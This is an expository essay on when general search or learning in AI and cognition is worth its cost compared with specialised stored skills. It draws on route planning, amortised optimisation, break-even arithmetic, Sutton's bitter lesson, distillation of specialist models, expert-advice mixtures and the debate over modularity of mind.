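# General learners and specialised solutions: when general search is worth its cost

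## Searching for an answer or using a stored skill: what each costs

People, animals and computer programs can work out the answer to a problem when they need it, or they can use a skill they acquired earlier. Working it out can handle unfamiliar problems, but it takes time and effort on each occasion. A stored skill is quick and takes little effort to use, but it has to be built first and helps only with the kind of problem it fits. In artificial intelligence (AI), this trade-off has become a dispute over whether one general learner, many specialists or some combination will do best.

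A driver who has just moved to a new city needs to get to work. On the first morning she studies a map, considers a few roads, rejects one with a long detour and picks another. This is *search*, which means generating possibilities and testing them until one is good enough. After a few weeks of the same trip, she makes every turn without thinking about it. She has *compiled* the results of her search into a stored skill, which she can use without searching again. The skill is a *specialist* because it handles only one family of tasks, here the trips between home and that office. It won't help her find the hospital, so she will go back to the map for that. The driver herself is a *general learner*, because she can learn to solve many kinds of problem, including kinds that nobody prepared her for.

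The two ways of getting to work seem to rely on different parts of the brain. The review *Striatal and hippocampal contributions to flexible navigation in rats and humans* describes an experiment in which people moved around a virtual town. The caudate nucleus, a structure associated with habits, was more active when they followed a set route. The front of the hippocampus, which supports memory for places, was more active when they had to find their own way. The division isn't clean, since rodent studies also implicate the wider region around the caudate in flexible behaviour.

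The same choice arises in route planning, where the time and memory each method needs are easy to measure. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares methods on a road map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. The standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm, explores outward from the starting point until it reaches the destination. On an average query it examines 9.3 million junctions and takes 2.2 seconds. A method called contraction hierarchies first spends five minutes adding shortcuts to the map. It then examines 280 junctions per query and takes 110 millionths of a second, so it saves more time than the preparation took after about 137 queries. Storing the answer to every possible query would require more than a petabyte of memory. The prepared methods are fast because of the structure of road networks, and on some other kinds of network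 most of them are hardly faster than Dijkstra's algorithm.

### Three meanings of "general"

The word "general" causes a lot of confusion in this debate because it can mean that a system handles many tasks now, that it learns new tasks quickly, or that it could solve every possible task.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is popularly understood as the ability to handle many tasks now. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), which sorts definitions of AGI into families, acknowledges that breadth is usefully observable, since anyone can list tasks and measure performance on each. But the list never ends, and a large enough collection of narrow programs could come close to meeting the definition. Such definitions also ignore costs, including the cost of building each program.

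In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. He treated skill as the output of that process. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play chess equally well, but one needs a thousand practice games and the other needs ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent. A general learner in this sense can develop a new specialised skill with little practice.

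Solving every possible task is a much stronger demand, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that it is either impossible or empty. A wide enough set of tasks includes problems that no algorithm can always solve, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. If one narrows the set until a single system can solve everything in it, "general" just means competent within that set.

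People often switch between these meanings when they argue. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that human intelligence is general at all. They write that Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he isn't good at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had objected that this line of argument confuses general with universal intelligence. He said a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these and can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

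Both sides could be right. The claim assumes "enough time, memory and data", so it could be true even if people are hopelessly slow at most things. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit to his skill at chess, but they are little evidence of how fast he could learn another skill.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Machine learning has more exact terms for working out an answer and for having one ready. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes *direct optimisation*, in which a system computes the best response on the spot, from *amortised optimisation*, in which a system learns a function from examples and then only evaluates it. Amortising a cost means spreading it over many later uses.

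*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives the formal version. Let x be a problem, y a possible answer and f(y; x) the score of that answer, where lower is better. For the driver, x is a start, a destination and the state of the traffic, y is a route, and f is the number of minutes it takes. A direct optimiser searches for the y that makes f(y; x) smallest, and repeats the search for each new x.

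An amortised optimiser starts with a function h with adjustable parameters. Training draws many problems from some distribution p(x) and adjusts the parameters to lower the average of f(h(x); x). Alternatively, it trains h to match solutions found by search, which requires running that search first. A new problem then requires only one evaluation of h(x), which can be much faster than searching. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network needs 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 problems that take 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality.

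Training lowers the average loss over problems drawn from p(x), but it doesn't guarantee good answers to other kinds of problem. In its basic form, which Amos calls fully amortised, the function also doesn't evaluate f after training, so it can't detect when its answer to an unfamiliar problem is bad. The Conjecture essay illustrates the difference with chess. A program that searches through possible moves needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while a purely amortised player would have to train on millions of games. With unlimited computation, the searching program would find the best move, but the amortised player would reach only the best possible summary of its examples, which may not contain that move.

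Many systems combine search with stored skill. The Go program AlphaGo searches, but a trained network steers it towards promising moves, and a learned estimate of who is winning lets it stop searching before the end of the game. Amos describes "semi-amortised" methods, which can improve a learned first guess with a few steps of ordinary optimisation. For AI agents that do office work, *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) suggests compiling mechanical steps, such as copying a value from one output into the next command, and calling the language model only where the task needs judgment.

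A system can be direct or amortised regardless of whether it is general or specialised. A chess program that only searches is still narrow. A large language model is amortised, since it produces each piece of text in one pass through a trained network, yet it covers an immense range of tasks.

Language models can also search more by writing out their reasoning before they act, but they have to do it again for every task. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, found that switching on the reasoning mode of GPT-5.4-mini multiplied its output per task by 3.0 to 5.1 on four benchmarks. Much of that reasoning rederived the same procedures. So they had a coding agent read the records of 35 to 50 earlier tasks in each domain and write the recurring lessons down as a page or two of instructions, for $1.28 to $2.44 in the cases where they report the cost. One lesson, from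 a simulated household, was that "put a cool tomato in microwave" requires an explicit command to cool the tomato. With neither reasoning nor the instructions, the model put the tomato in the microwave without cooling it, then looked around twenty times.

### The break-even rule

When is a specialist worth building? Suppose that it costs B to build and s each time it runs, and that the general method costs g each time. After n uses the general method has cost g × n and the specialist has cost B + s × n. The specialist is cheaper when

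B + s × n < g × n, which rearranges to n > B / (g − s).

The right-hand side is the *break-even number*, the number of uses after which the specialist has saved as many resources as it took to build. This number exists only if s is smaller than g, because otherwise the specialist saves nothing per use.

Suppose a specialist takes 100 minutes to build (B) and 1 minute to run (s), while solving the problem afresh takes 5 minutes. Each use saves 4 minutes, so the two methods break even after 100 / 4 = 25 uses, when both have taken 125 minutes. From the 26th use on, the specialist takes less time in total. After 100 uses, it has taken 200 minutes and the general method 500. The specialist's average time over n uses, B/n + s, falls from 101 minutes for a single use to 5 minutes at break-even and 2 minutes at 100 uses.

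If running the specialist costs almost nothing, the rule simplifies to B / g. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) treats web automation this way. An agent's costs grow in proportion to the number of runs if it consults a language model at every step of every run, but stay roughly constant if it consults the model once, to write a reusable script. Measured break-even numbers range from five or fewer to dozens within one area of statistics, according to *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022).

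If the task changes after 20 uses and the old specialist no longer works, the general method will have taken 100 minutes by then and the specialist 120. Building a replacement takes another 100 minutes, and if the new task also lasts for 20 uses, the replacement loses another 20 minutes. If the task keeps changing this often, specialising never saves time, even over thousands of uses. Whether a specialist is worth building therefore depends on how many uses come before the next change, which the builder has to guess in advance.

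### What the rule leaves out

Even B is hard to estimate. The driver built her habit with almost no extra effort, because it formed during trips she had to make anyway. In other cases, B also includes failed attempts. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a strong AI model wrote robot skills in simulation, which then ran as plain code without the model. Skills whose first draft was good enough cost $4.29 to $8.22 each. Counting the 13 attempts that produced nothing, the cost was $55 per finished skill, and three of the seven tasks never yielded a skill.

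The time per use should include time lost to errors. If the specialist in the example makes a mistake one time in ten, and each mistake takes 30 minutes to fix, it takes an average of 4 minutes per use instead of 1, and the break-even number rises from 25 to 100. At 40 minutes per mistake, it never breaks even. The general method also makes mistakes, so only the difference in time lost to them matters. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) describes this problem in statistics, where trained networks give near-instant estimates that are less reliable for any single data set than slow sampling. It proposes checking each fast estimate and falling back on slower methods when the check fails.

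Specialists can also be more accurate. With the written instructions of Singh and colleagues and no reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini scored 78.7% on the household tasks, compared with 71.3% when it used reasoning. On telephone-support tasks, which depend on long chains of details about one customer, it scored only 33.3% with the instructions and 45.0% with reasoning. Instructions for retail support lowered a second model's score from 60.0% to 55.8%, a small difference on 40 test tasks.

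The comparison so far also leaves out upkeep. When traffic changes, the shortcuts on a prepared road map go out of date. *Customizable Contraction Hierarchies* (2014) reports that rebuilding the standard shortcuts takes 109 seconds on 12 processor cores, which is too slow if travel times change every minute. Bast and colleagues describe an alternative that does the slow part of the preparation once, for the layout of the roads, and then updates travel times in about 0.37 seconds. Its queries are about fifteen times slower than those of contraction hierarchies, but still more than a thousand times faster than plain search.

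The system also has to choose the right specialist. A driver who sets off for the hospital and ends up at her office has applied a good skill to the wrong trip. Choosing also takes time, a difficulty that computer scientists met decades ago in planning programs that stored rules from problems they had solved. They called it the *utility problem*. *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* reports that in one such program, the time spent checking which rules applied grew with training until it wiped out the gains from having them. *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* cites a theorem that a single redundant rule, even one that is quick to check, can exponentially increase the total computation needed to prove theorems. The running cost s therefore depends on how many other skills are stored and how the system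 looks them up.

Finally, the rule leaves out *transfer*, which is when learning from one task helps with another. A driver who has learned her way around one city may read the map of the next one faster. If practice on other problems cuts the general method's time in the example from 5 minutes to 3, the break-even number doubles to 50, and a specialist that looked worth building may no longer be. Transfer can also help the specialists, if building one makes the next one quicker to build.

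The disagreement is largely about how far learning transfers. The essay *is general intelligence simple* contrasts a compact intelligence, where one method works in every domain and improving it helps in all of them, with an ensemble of narrow methods, where most domains need their own learning. A commenter pointed out that an ensemble could be fixed or could come from a general process that keeps producing new methods, and that improving such a process would help in many domains.

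That leaves three views. The first is that a single general learner will eventually outperform whatever people build for particular tasks, because it keeps improving with more data and computation. The second is that specialists will do better, because time, energy and memory are limited, and a system that uses them on one family of tasks will outperform one that spreads them over many. The third is that general intelligence is itself a process that finds specialised skills and stores them for reuse.

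## The case for one general learner

The best-known argument for general learners comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

His argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers work as if it were constant, because it hardly changes within a single project. On that timescale, the quickest way to improve a program is to write in what people know about the task. This works, and researchers find it satisfying to see their own ideas at work in a machine. A few years later, much more computation is available. Search can use it to test more possibilities, and learning can use it to fit larger models to more data, but hand-written knowledge gains little.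 That knowledge can even hold progress back, because it makes programs complicated and researchers grow attached to it. Progress levels off until someone tries a simpler method with more computation.

Sutton's cases follow this pattern. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features with neural networks, although Sutton acknowledges that these still have a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution, which looks for the same pattern everywhere in an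 image.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes to computing power at least half of the improvement in each of five fields: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. One extra unit of computing did very little, but computing power in these fields had grown by 38% to 145% a year since 1990, and even the lower rate multiplies it by 25 in a decade. The estimate includes gains from the changes in algorithms that the added computing required, so some of the share attributed to computing reflects human ingenuity.

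*The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) gives theoretical support to the idea that knowledge helps most at an early stage. In its formal model, a learner's concepts make up for scarce data and lose their value when data are abundant. The model doesn't show that concepts become harmful, so it doesn't support Sutton's stronger claim that built-in knowledge holds progress back. That claim rests on a handful of historical cases that he picked himself.

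The cases also support general methods better than they support general systems. The program that beat Kasparov could play only chess. Applying search and learning to one task with a huge amount of computation produces a specialist that is still consistent with the bitter lesson.

Sutton doubts that large language models are the general systems that the lesson predicts. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that these models use massive computation but also take in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel asked why such a system couldn't start out as a language model. Sutton said that nothing rules it out in principle, but that people who start from human knowledge have always got locked into it. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has since co-founded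 Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts.

### Copying skills from one model to another

The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that one system should learn all the tasks because specialisation is a workaround for human limits. A doctor who wants to practise law has to study for years, because nobody can copy a lawyer's knowledge into her head. She also can't use her brain for law and medicine at the same moment. So people divide the work and need markets and contracts to coordinate it.

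AI models can share what they learn much more easily. The essay expects a model that masters contract law to pass the skill to others by sharing the relevant parameters, "like copying a file". Developers would then do best to use their computation on one enormous model that learns every skill, and its parts would have no more reason to trade with each other than the two halves of a brain. The essay assumes that leading language models already do best at nearly everything, with Go among the exceptions.

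Copying a whole model is easy, but moving one skill into a different model takes more work. A commenter on the essay compared this to adding someone else's software library to a project, which takes a lot of effort and may introduce security risks.

Developers can move skills from several specialised models into one. They often start by training copies of one base model, each for a different field. A combined model, the student, then writes its own answers to practice questions. At each word, the specialist in that field supplies its probabilities for the next word, and training adjusts the student's parameters so that its probabilities match. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) uses this method, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and aims to fit the abilities of all the specialists into a model no larger than any one of them. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) first merges the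 parameters of five specialists, each the best in its own field and weaker elsewhere, to give the student a head start.

Sometimes even the training is unnecessary. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combined specialists by direct calculation, using a few hundred of their own answers. The combined model came close to each specialist in its field and was more accurate on average than either. This works only if the specialists share a base model. If they differ from the student in size or architecture, the student still has to train.

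So one model can absorb the skills of several, at least when they are closely related, but in all these cases someone had to train the specialists first. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) started with a strong generalist trained on mixed tasks and still used specialists to improve it, because they did substantially better in their own areas. Here specialisation is a stage in building the general model, which is a weaker conclusion than the essay's.

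### What a mixture of predictors guarantees

The essay also appeals to mathematics, where one predictor can provably do almost as well as the best of many. Suppose n predictors each give probabilities for the next event, such as rain tomorrow. If a predictor gave probability p to what then happened, its loss is log2(1/p) bits. The loss is 0 bits if it was certain, 1 bit if it gave a 50% chance and 3.3 bits if it gave 10%. Over a sequence of events x, its losses add up to log2(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the product of the probabilities it gave to the events that happened.

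A *Bayesian mixture* combines the predictors. If it starts by trusting them all equally, it gives the sequence the average of their probabilities:

P_mix(x) = [P_1(x) + P_2(x) + … + P_n(x)] / n.

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the best predictor's term alone. Therefore P_mix(x) ≥ P_best(x) / n, and taking logarithms gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the best predictor + log2(n).

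For 1,000 predictors, log2(n) is about 10 bits. The mixture's total loss exceeds the best predictor's by at most this amount, whether the sequence contains a hundred events or a billion, and nobody has to know in advance which predictor is best.

The mixture does this by shifting weight, after each event, towards the predictors that gave that event a higher probability. Say one forecaster always gives rain a 90% chance, another always gives it 50%, and it rains for ten days. If the mixture starts with equal weights, its forecast is 70% on the first day and 76% on the second. After the tenth day, the first forecaster has 99.7% of the weight. The mixture's total loss is 2.52 bits and the better forecaster's is 1.52, so the gap is just under log2(2) = 1 bit.

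The idealised models in the essay extend this to every computable predictor and start with less weight on complicated ones. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that Bayesian mixtures have only slightly more loss than a predictor that uses the true probability distribution of the data.

But a general learner faces many tasks, and the best single predictor overall may be mediocre at each. It would be fairer to compare the mixture with a forecaster who switches to the right specialist whenever the task changes. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) does this by mixing over sequences of predictors. For 10,000 events, 1,000 predictors and nine switches, there are about 2^201 possible sequences. A mixture that gives them equal initial weight therefore loses at most 201 bits to the best sequence, or 0.02 bits per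 event.

But a plain mixture has to run all 1,000 predictors at every step to compute its average. If each predictor takes s units of computation per use, the mixture takes 1,000 × s to be nearly as accurate as one specialist that takes s. Koolen and de Rooij point out that the standard mixture also can't do better than its best member. Someone also has to build all 1,000 predictors first.

One way to reduce the amount of advice needed is to consult fewer predictors. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) studies a learner that consults only M of N predictors in each round. Its limit on the extra loss grows in proportion to √(N/M). Consulting 10 of 1,000 predictors therefore takes a hundredth as much advice as consulting all of them, but makes the limit ten times larger. Unlike the fixed 10 bits, this limit also grows with the number of rounds.

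Another approach is to train a network to imitate the mixture. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used sequences of simulated coin flips in which the coin's bias changed at hidden moments. The ideal predictor averages over an enormous number of possibilities for when the changes happened. The researchers trained their networks only to predict the next flip, without building in a known algorithm that computes this average efficiently. The networks learned to predict about as well as the ideal predictor.

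Such a network is an amortised version of the mixture, so it takes little compute to run but loses the mathematical guarantee. The networks were trained on sequences of 256 flips. In an example twice as long, an LSTM stayed stable throughout, but a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, performed poorly from flip 256 onward.

### When generality pays even if specialists perform better

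A general system might be worth having even if it is worse than a specialist at every task. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, has given several reasons for this. He has also made the opposite case, pointing out, for instance, that it was easier to build a program that plays one Atari game well than one that plays them all.

One reason to train a general learner is that data for any single task may be scarce. Shakespeare wrote only 154 sonnets, so to build a program that writes Shakespearean sonnets, it helps to train a model on all kinds of English text first and then adjust it on the sonnets. If there were a trillion of them, the most efficient method would probably be to train on nothing else. As Garfinkel noted, scarce data is an argument for general training, and the finished program could still be narrow.

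It is also hard to know which tasks will come up. Suppose a specialist that is certain to be needed would break even after 25 uses. If there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone will need it, it has to be used 125 times when someone does in order to break even on average. A general system avoids that risk, and its users don't have to find out which existing specialist suits a new task.

Separate AI systems working on one job also have to coordinate, and this can take more effort than their different skills save. Three people who cook a meal together, for example, have to agree on who does what and keep track of each other's progress.

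Garfinkel thought that supporters of Eric Drexler's "AI services", a vision of AI as a large collection of narrow systems, would reply that if AI speeds up research enough, it could produce new specialists on demand and coordinate them. He wasn't sure whether this was convincing in the long run. Producing specialists on demand would make a wrong guess about future tasks matter less, but it wouldn't increase the amount of Shakespeare's writing available to learn from.

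A general system may also be easier to use. Each specialised program has its own commands, while a language model takes any request in ordinary words, including requests for tasks that no specialised program handles. The convenience of a single interface is a weaker reason than the others, since a chat window could also pass each request to a hidden specialised program.

### Does every job make its own specialist?

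A commenter on *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* objected that even the most powerful model needs context for each job, such as a company's records and rules when doing its accounts. The commenter argued that this information turns the model into a specialised AI, whether it comes through training or in a prompt, and that a world with limited resources will contain many of these rather than one universal mind.

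The essay's author replied that any worker, human or machine, has to know which job to do, but that a single model could have experience of many jobs and use whatever the current job requires. The model would then have little left to learn, mostly who its clients and colleagues are and what they want. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and part of that time is spent learning general professional skills that the model would already have.

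Others doubted that models could share experience so easily. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so pasting in what other copies have learned works only until that space is full. Learning on the job by changing the parameters would avoid this limit, but copies that have learned different things may no longer be able to exchange skills, and new learning can overwrite old. This is a problem for anyone who accepts both Sutton's argument and the essay's, because the constant learning that Sutton wants could make copying harder. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Oak Lab's founders, Sutton calls the overwriting problem "totally curable", but curing it would still leave the copies different from one another.

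Some context is also private. One commenter mentioned a company's internal documents and a model's own earlier reasoning, which other copies of the model can't see by default. More computation doesn't make this context available, because the company may have good reasons to keep its documents private.

I think the objection is right about how people use these models, but it only slightly weakens the economic case for training a general one. A copy that has read a company's records works as a specialist, but it can be very cheap because nobody has to train it from scratch. The same model can also take on a different job an hour later.

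The harder question is whether one model could hold the context for all jobs at once. One commenter expected a single model that can learn any job quickly, but not one that knows them all, because important new contexts will appear at least as fast as models gain the capacity to learn them. The author agreed that the number of possible contexts is exponential but doubted that this is true of the jobs people actually do, and neither of them gave figures.

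## The case for building specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that limited resources favour specialised AI. In support, they claim that people are also specialists and only feel like generalists.

Evolution made people good at what survival in the physical world required, such as walking, seeing and planning. These skills feel easy but have been hard to build into computers, which mastered the seemingly harder game of chess long ago. This pattern is known as Moravec's paradox. The skills people can learn, including those of doctors, plumbers and chess players, may all lie within the range that human brains happen to suit, even though people seem able to learn anything. People rarely notice the abilities they lack, such as navigating by echoes as bats do.

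LeCun put this more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He said people are terrible at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", though he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He was amazed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

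Chess is a weak example for Hassabis, because people designed it for other people and would have dropped a game that nobody could follow. The 747 is a better one, since nobody chose the laws of aerodynamics to suit the human brain. But thousands of engineers built it, using instruments and a long written tradition, so it is better evidence of what people can learn together than of what a single brain can learn. Both men accept that a brain is tuned to some problems, but they disagree about how far beyond those it can learn.

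### Why breadth might cost performance

The simplest argument Goldfeder and colleagues make is that a system that divides a fixed amount of energy evenly among its tasks has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, and that each share approaches zero as the number grows without limit. With 1,000 units of energy, 10 tasks get 100 units each, and 1,000 tasks get one unit each. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which say roughly that no method is best for every possible problem.

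The division is right only if nothing learned for one task helps with another. Suppose that each of 20 office jobs requires 80 units of training in language and 20 units in the job itself. Twenty separate specialists then need 20 × 100 = 2,000 units, while a single system that learns language once needs 80 + 20 × 20 = 480. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that shared structure can help, but they point out that tasks can also interfere with each other. This is called *negative transfer*, and it happens when training on one task changes the parameters in ways that make the system worse at another. Whether breadth reduces performance depends on how much the tasks share and how much they interfere, and the paper doesn't measure either.

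They also argue that even simply stated planning problems take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, and that a specialist can avoid this by handling only problems with a convenient structure. The fast route planners described earlier do this with road networks. But a general learner can also avoid the worst case if it can discover the structure for itself.

Their main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein structure with a design and training aimed at that one task. They expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it developed specialised parts internally. Some large models already send each input to a subset of their parameters, which they take as an acknowledgment that specialisation is necessary. But allowing for specialised parts inside a general system weakens their case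 considerably, because someone who wants one system for every job can accept them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also say they agree with Sutton's bitter lesson. As computing power grows, people building a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but they will still do better by training it specifically on proteins.

### Is adaptability another name for generality?

In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), a system that could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks people can't. It wouldn't need all these skills at once. They measure progress by how fast it acquires new ones. They expect self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which predict the results of actions, to help, but the definition doesn't depend on either.

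If "general" means able to learn new tasks quickly, SAI is an extremely general goal, because it covers every human task and more. The paper acknowledges that its definition is closest to Chollet's, but objects to his calling it general and to measuring progress against people. A commenter in the discussion of *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* similarly pointed out that LeCun denies AGI exists but expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which is what most people mean by AGI.

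SAI rejects the demand that one system perform every task as soon as it is switched on. A company could therefore use a fast, general learner to make two specialist programs, one that predicts protein structures and another that folds laundry, and sell them separately.

The proposed measure would also give a perfect score to a program that already contains a skill for every task on a test, because the program needs no time to adapt, even though it learns nothing. Chollet's definition avoids this by taking built-in knowledge and experience into account. Speed also ignores range. A system that takes a day to master each of ten tasks is faster than one that takes a week to master each of a thousand, but the second is much closer to what SAI is supposed to be. The paper also leaves open what makes a task useful, even though that determines which tasks beyond human ability count.

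### A mind made of modules

Evolutionary psychologists had made a similar argument about the human mind three decades earlier. Cosmides and Tooby argued in *Origins of domain specificity* (1994) that natural selection equips the mind with many *modules*, parts dedicated to one kind of task, for problems that hunter-gatherers faced repeatedly. This view became known as *massive modularity*.

They argue partly from efficiency. When two problems need different solutions, a mechanism that serves both has to compromise, which is why the body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to remove poisons. Vervet monkeys climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes for an eagle, and stand on their hind legs to search the grass for a snake. They have a separate alarm call for each predator, since other monkeys couldn't tell from a single call which way to escape. The monkeys need three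 responses, but not necessarily three learning mechanisms, because one mechanism could in principle learn all three calls.

Cosmides and Tooby also made the stronger claim that a mind with nothing but general mechanisms could never have evolved, for three reasons.

One argument for specialists is that no single measure of success fits every problem. In evolutionary terms, having sex with close relatives is a mistake, but so is refusing to help them. A learner that discovered the first fact and generalised it to "avoid relatives" would do badly. Error has to be defined separately for mating, helping, trading and escaping from predators.

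Another argument for specialists is that some of the necessary facts are impossible to learn in one lifetime. Evolutionary theory predicts that an animal should help a relative when C < r × B, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, both counted in offspring, and r is how closely they are related. For a full brother r is ½. Suppose that helping her brother would mean 3 fewer offspring for a woman and 4 more for him. By this rule she shouldn't help, because 3 is more than ½ × 4 = 2. Her brother should want her to help, because her loss counts half as much to him as his own gain, and ½ × 3 = 1.5 is less than 4. Their mother is equally related to both and should also want it, because 3 is less than 4. The woman can't learn the right answer from anything she can see, and the people who might teach her have evolved to teach her the wrong one. Natural selection can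 find the rule because it acts on the results of different behaviour over thousands of generations.

The last reason is that an unguided learner has too many options. Ten possible actions at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences, and an animal with no built-in sense of what is relevant would starve or be eaten before it had evaluated them all.

### What general mechanisms can do

These arguments are aimed at a mind with only general mechanisms, and Cosmides and Tooby allowed that some general mechanisms could exist among specialised ones. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accepted that a purely general mind couldn't have evolved, but thought evolved motives could supply most of the missing guidance. Hunger narrows a child's options to things that might lead to food, and it goes away when one of them works. It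 doesn't specify the method, so the child can cry for a parent, copy someone who has food, find a new way by accident or make an elaborate plan.

So a goal can be specific and inborn while the means of reaching it are general. This deals well with the lack of a measure of success and with the excess of options. It helps less in the case of the brother, because evolution would still have to set how much his sister cares about his welfare compared with her own.

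Chiappe and MacDonald objected that a module links recurring cues to a response that worked in the past, so it can't solve a new problem. Cosmides and Tooby had called rare and new problems irrelevant, since selection acts only on situations that ancestors met. Chiappe and MacDonald replied that each problem may be new, but the need to deal with new problems recurs. In the past million years, for example, Europe switched repeatedly and unpredictably between moist forest and cold steppe, sometimes within decades, so a mechanism for coping with novelty would have been useful throughout.

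The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. To get it, a raven had to pull the string up with its beak, hold the slack with its foot and repeat this several times. Grabbing and holding may be innate, but the sequence was new. Some ravens solved the problem suddenly, soon after they first saw it, and Heinrich concluded that they had worked it out in their heads. But each pull also brings the meat visibly closer, which could guide a bird without a complete plan. Even then, the bird would be using general feedback to solve a problem its ancestors hadn't faced. Wild birds have learned stranger things. House sparrows, for example, learned to trigger the automatic doors of a bus station.

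Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, found the best evidence for general mechanisms in the way animals learn which events go together. A single equation, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, has helped to explain hundreds of experiments, including work on foraging honeybees, goldfish that learn to avoid something unpleasant, and human reasoning. In a simple form it says

change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what the animal expected).

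Suppose food counts as 1, the learning rate is 0.3 and a bell rings before each meal. The animal's expectation of food when it hears the bell rises from 0 to 0.3, then 0.51, then 0.66, in shrinking steps as the food becomes less surprising. If a light later comes on with a bell that already predicts the food perfectly, the food is no surprise, so the animal learns nothing about the light. The equation would be the same if the signal were a smell.

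That so many species follow one rule shows that a method with very little built-in content can be useful almost anywhere, which makes it harder to argue that generality always means incompetence. It doesn't prove that each animal has one general learning mechanism, because an animal could have separate mechanisms for food and danger that both follow the rule.

Egeland (2022), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, concluded that supporters of massive modularity no longer have the advantage in the debate. He thought a few general mechanisms could solve many problems if specialised ones, such as those for vision, supplied their input. He also cited the well-replicated finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This correlation is weaker evidence for general mechanisms than it looks, because it concerns differences between people. Many separate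 modules could all work a little better in one person than in another, for example because of better health.

Some of the dispute is about what a module is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who introduced the idea in 1983, listed features such as being fast, automatic and sealed off from other information. *Modularity in Cognition* argues that critics keep missing the central idea, functional specialisation. A module in that sense only has to do a particular job well. This makes massive modularity easier to defend but also less distinctive, since a mechanism for learning arbitrary connections between events might then qualify as a module.

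### The price of being ready for any goal

One drawback of generality is that an AI system has to handle information that may never be useful. *Orthogonality is expensive* explains this with a planner made of three separate parts: a world model that predicts what each action would lead to, a reward function that scores the results, and a planning procedure that picks the action with the best score. Swapping the reward function changes the system's goal, and the other two parts still work, but the system has to plan from scratch at every step.

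An amortised system avoids that computation but is tied to its goal, because the best actions for one reward may be terrible for another. If it is trained only on that reward, nothing in its training pushes it to learn anything irrelevant to the reward. Suppose a robot records 20 yes-or-no facts about each of 1,000 boxes in a warehouse, or 20,000 facts in all. If only three of the facts about each box matter for fetching it, a robot specialised for fetching needs to record only 3,000. But if dampness isn't one of those three, the specialised robot can't tell the owner later which boxes are damp, because it never recorded that information and better planning can't recover it.

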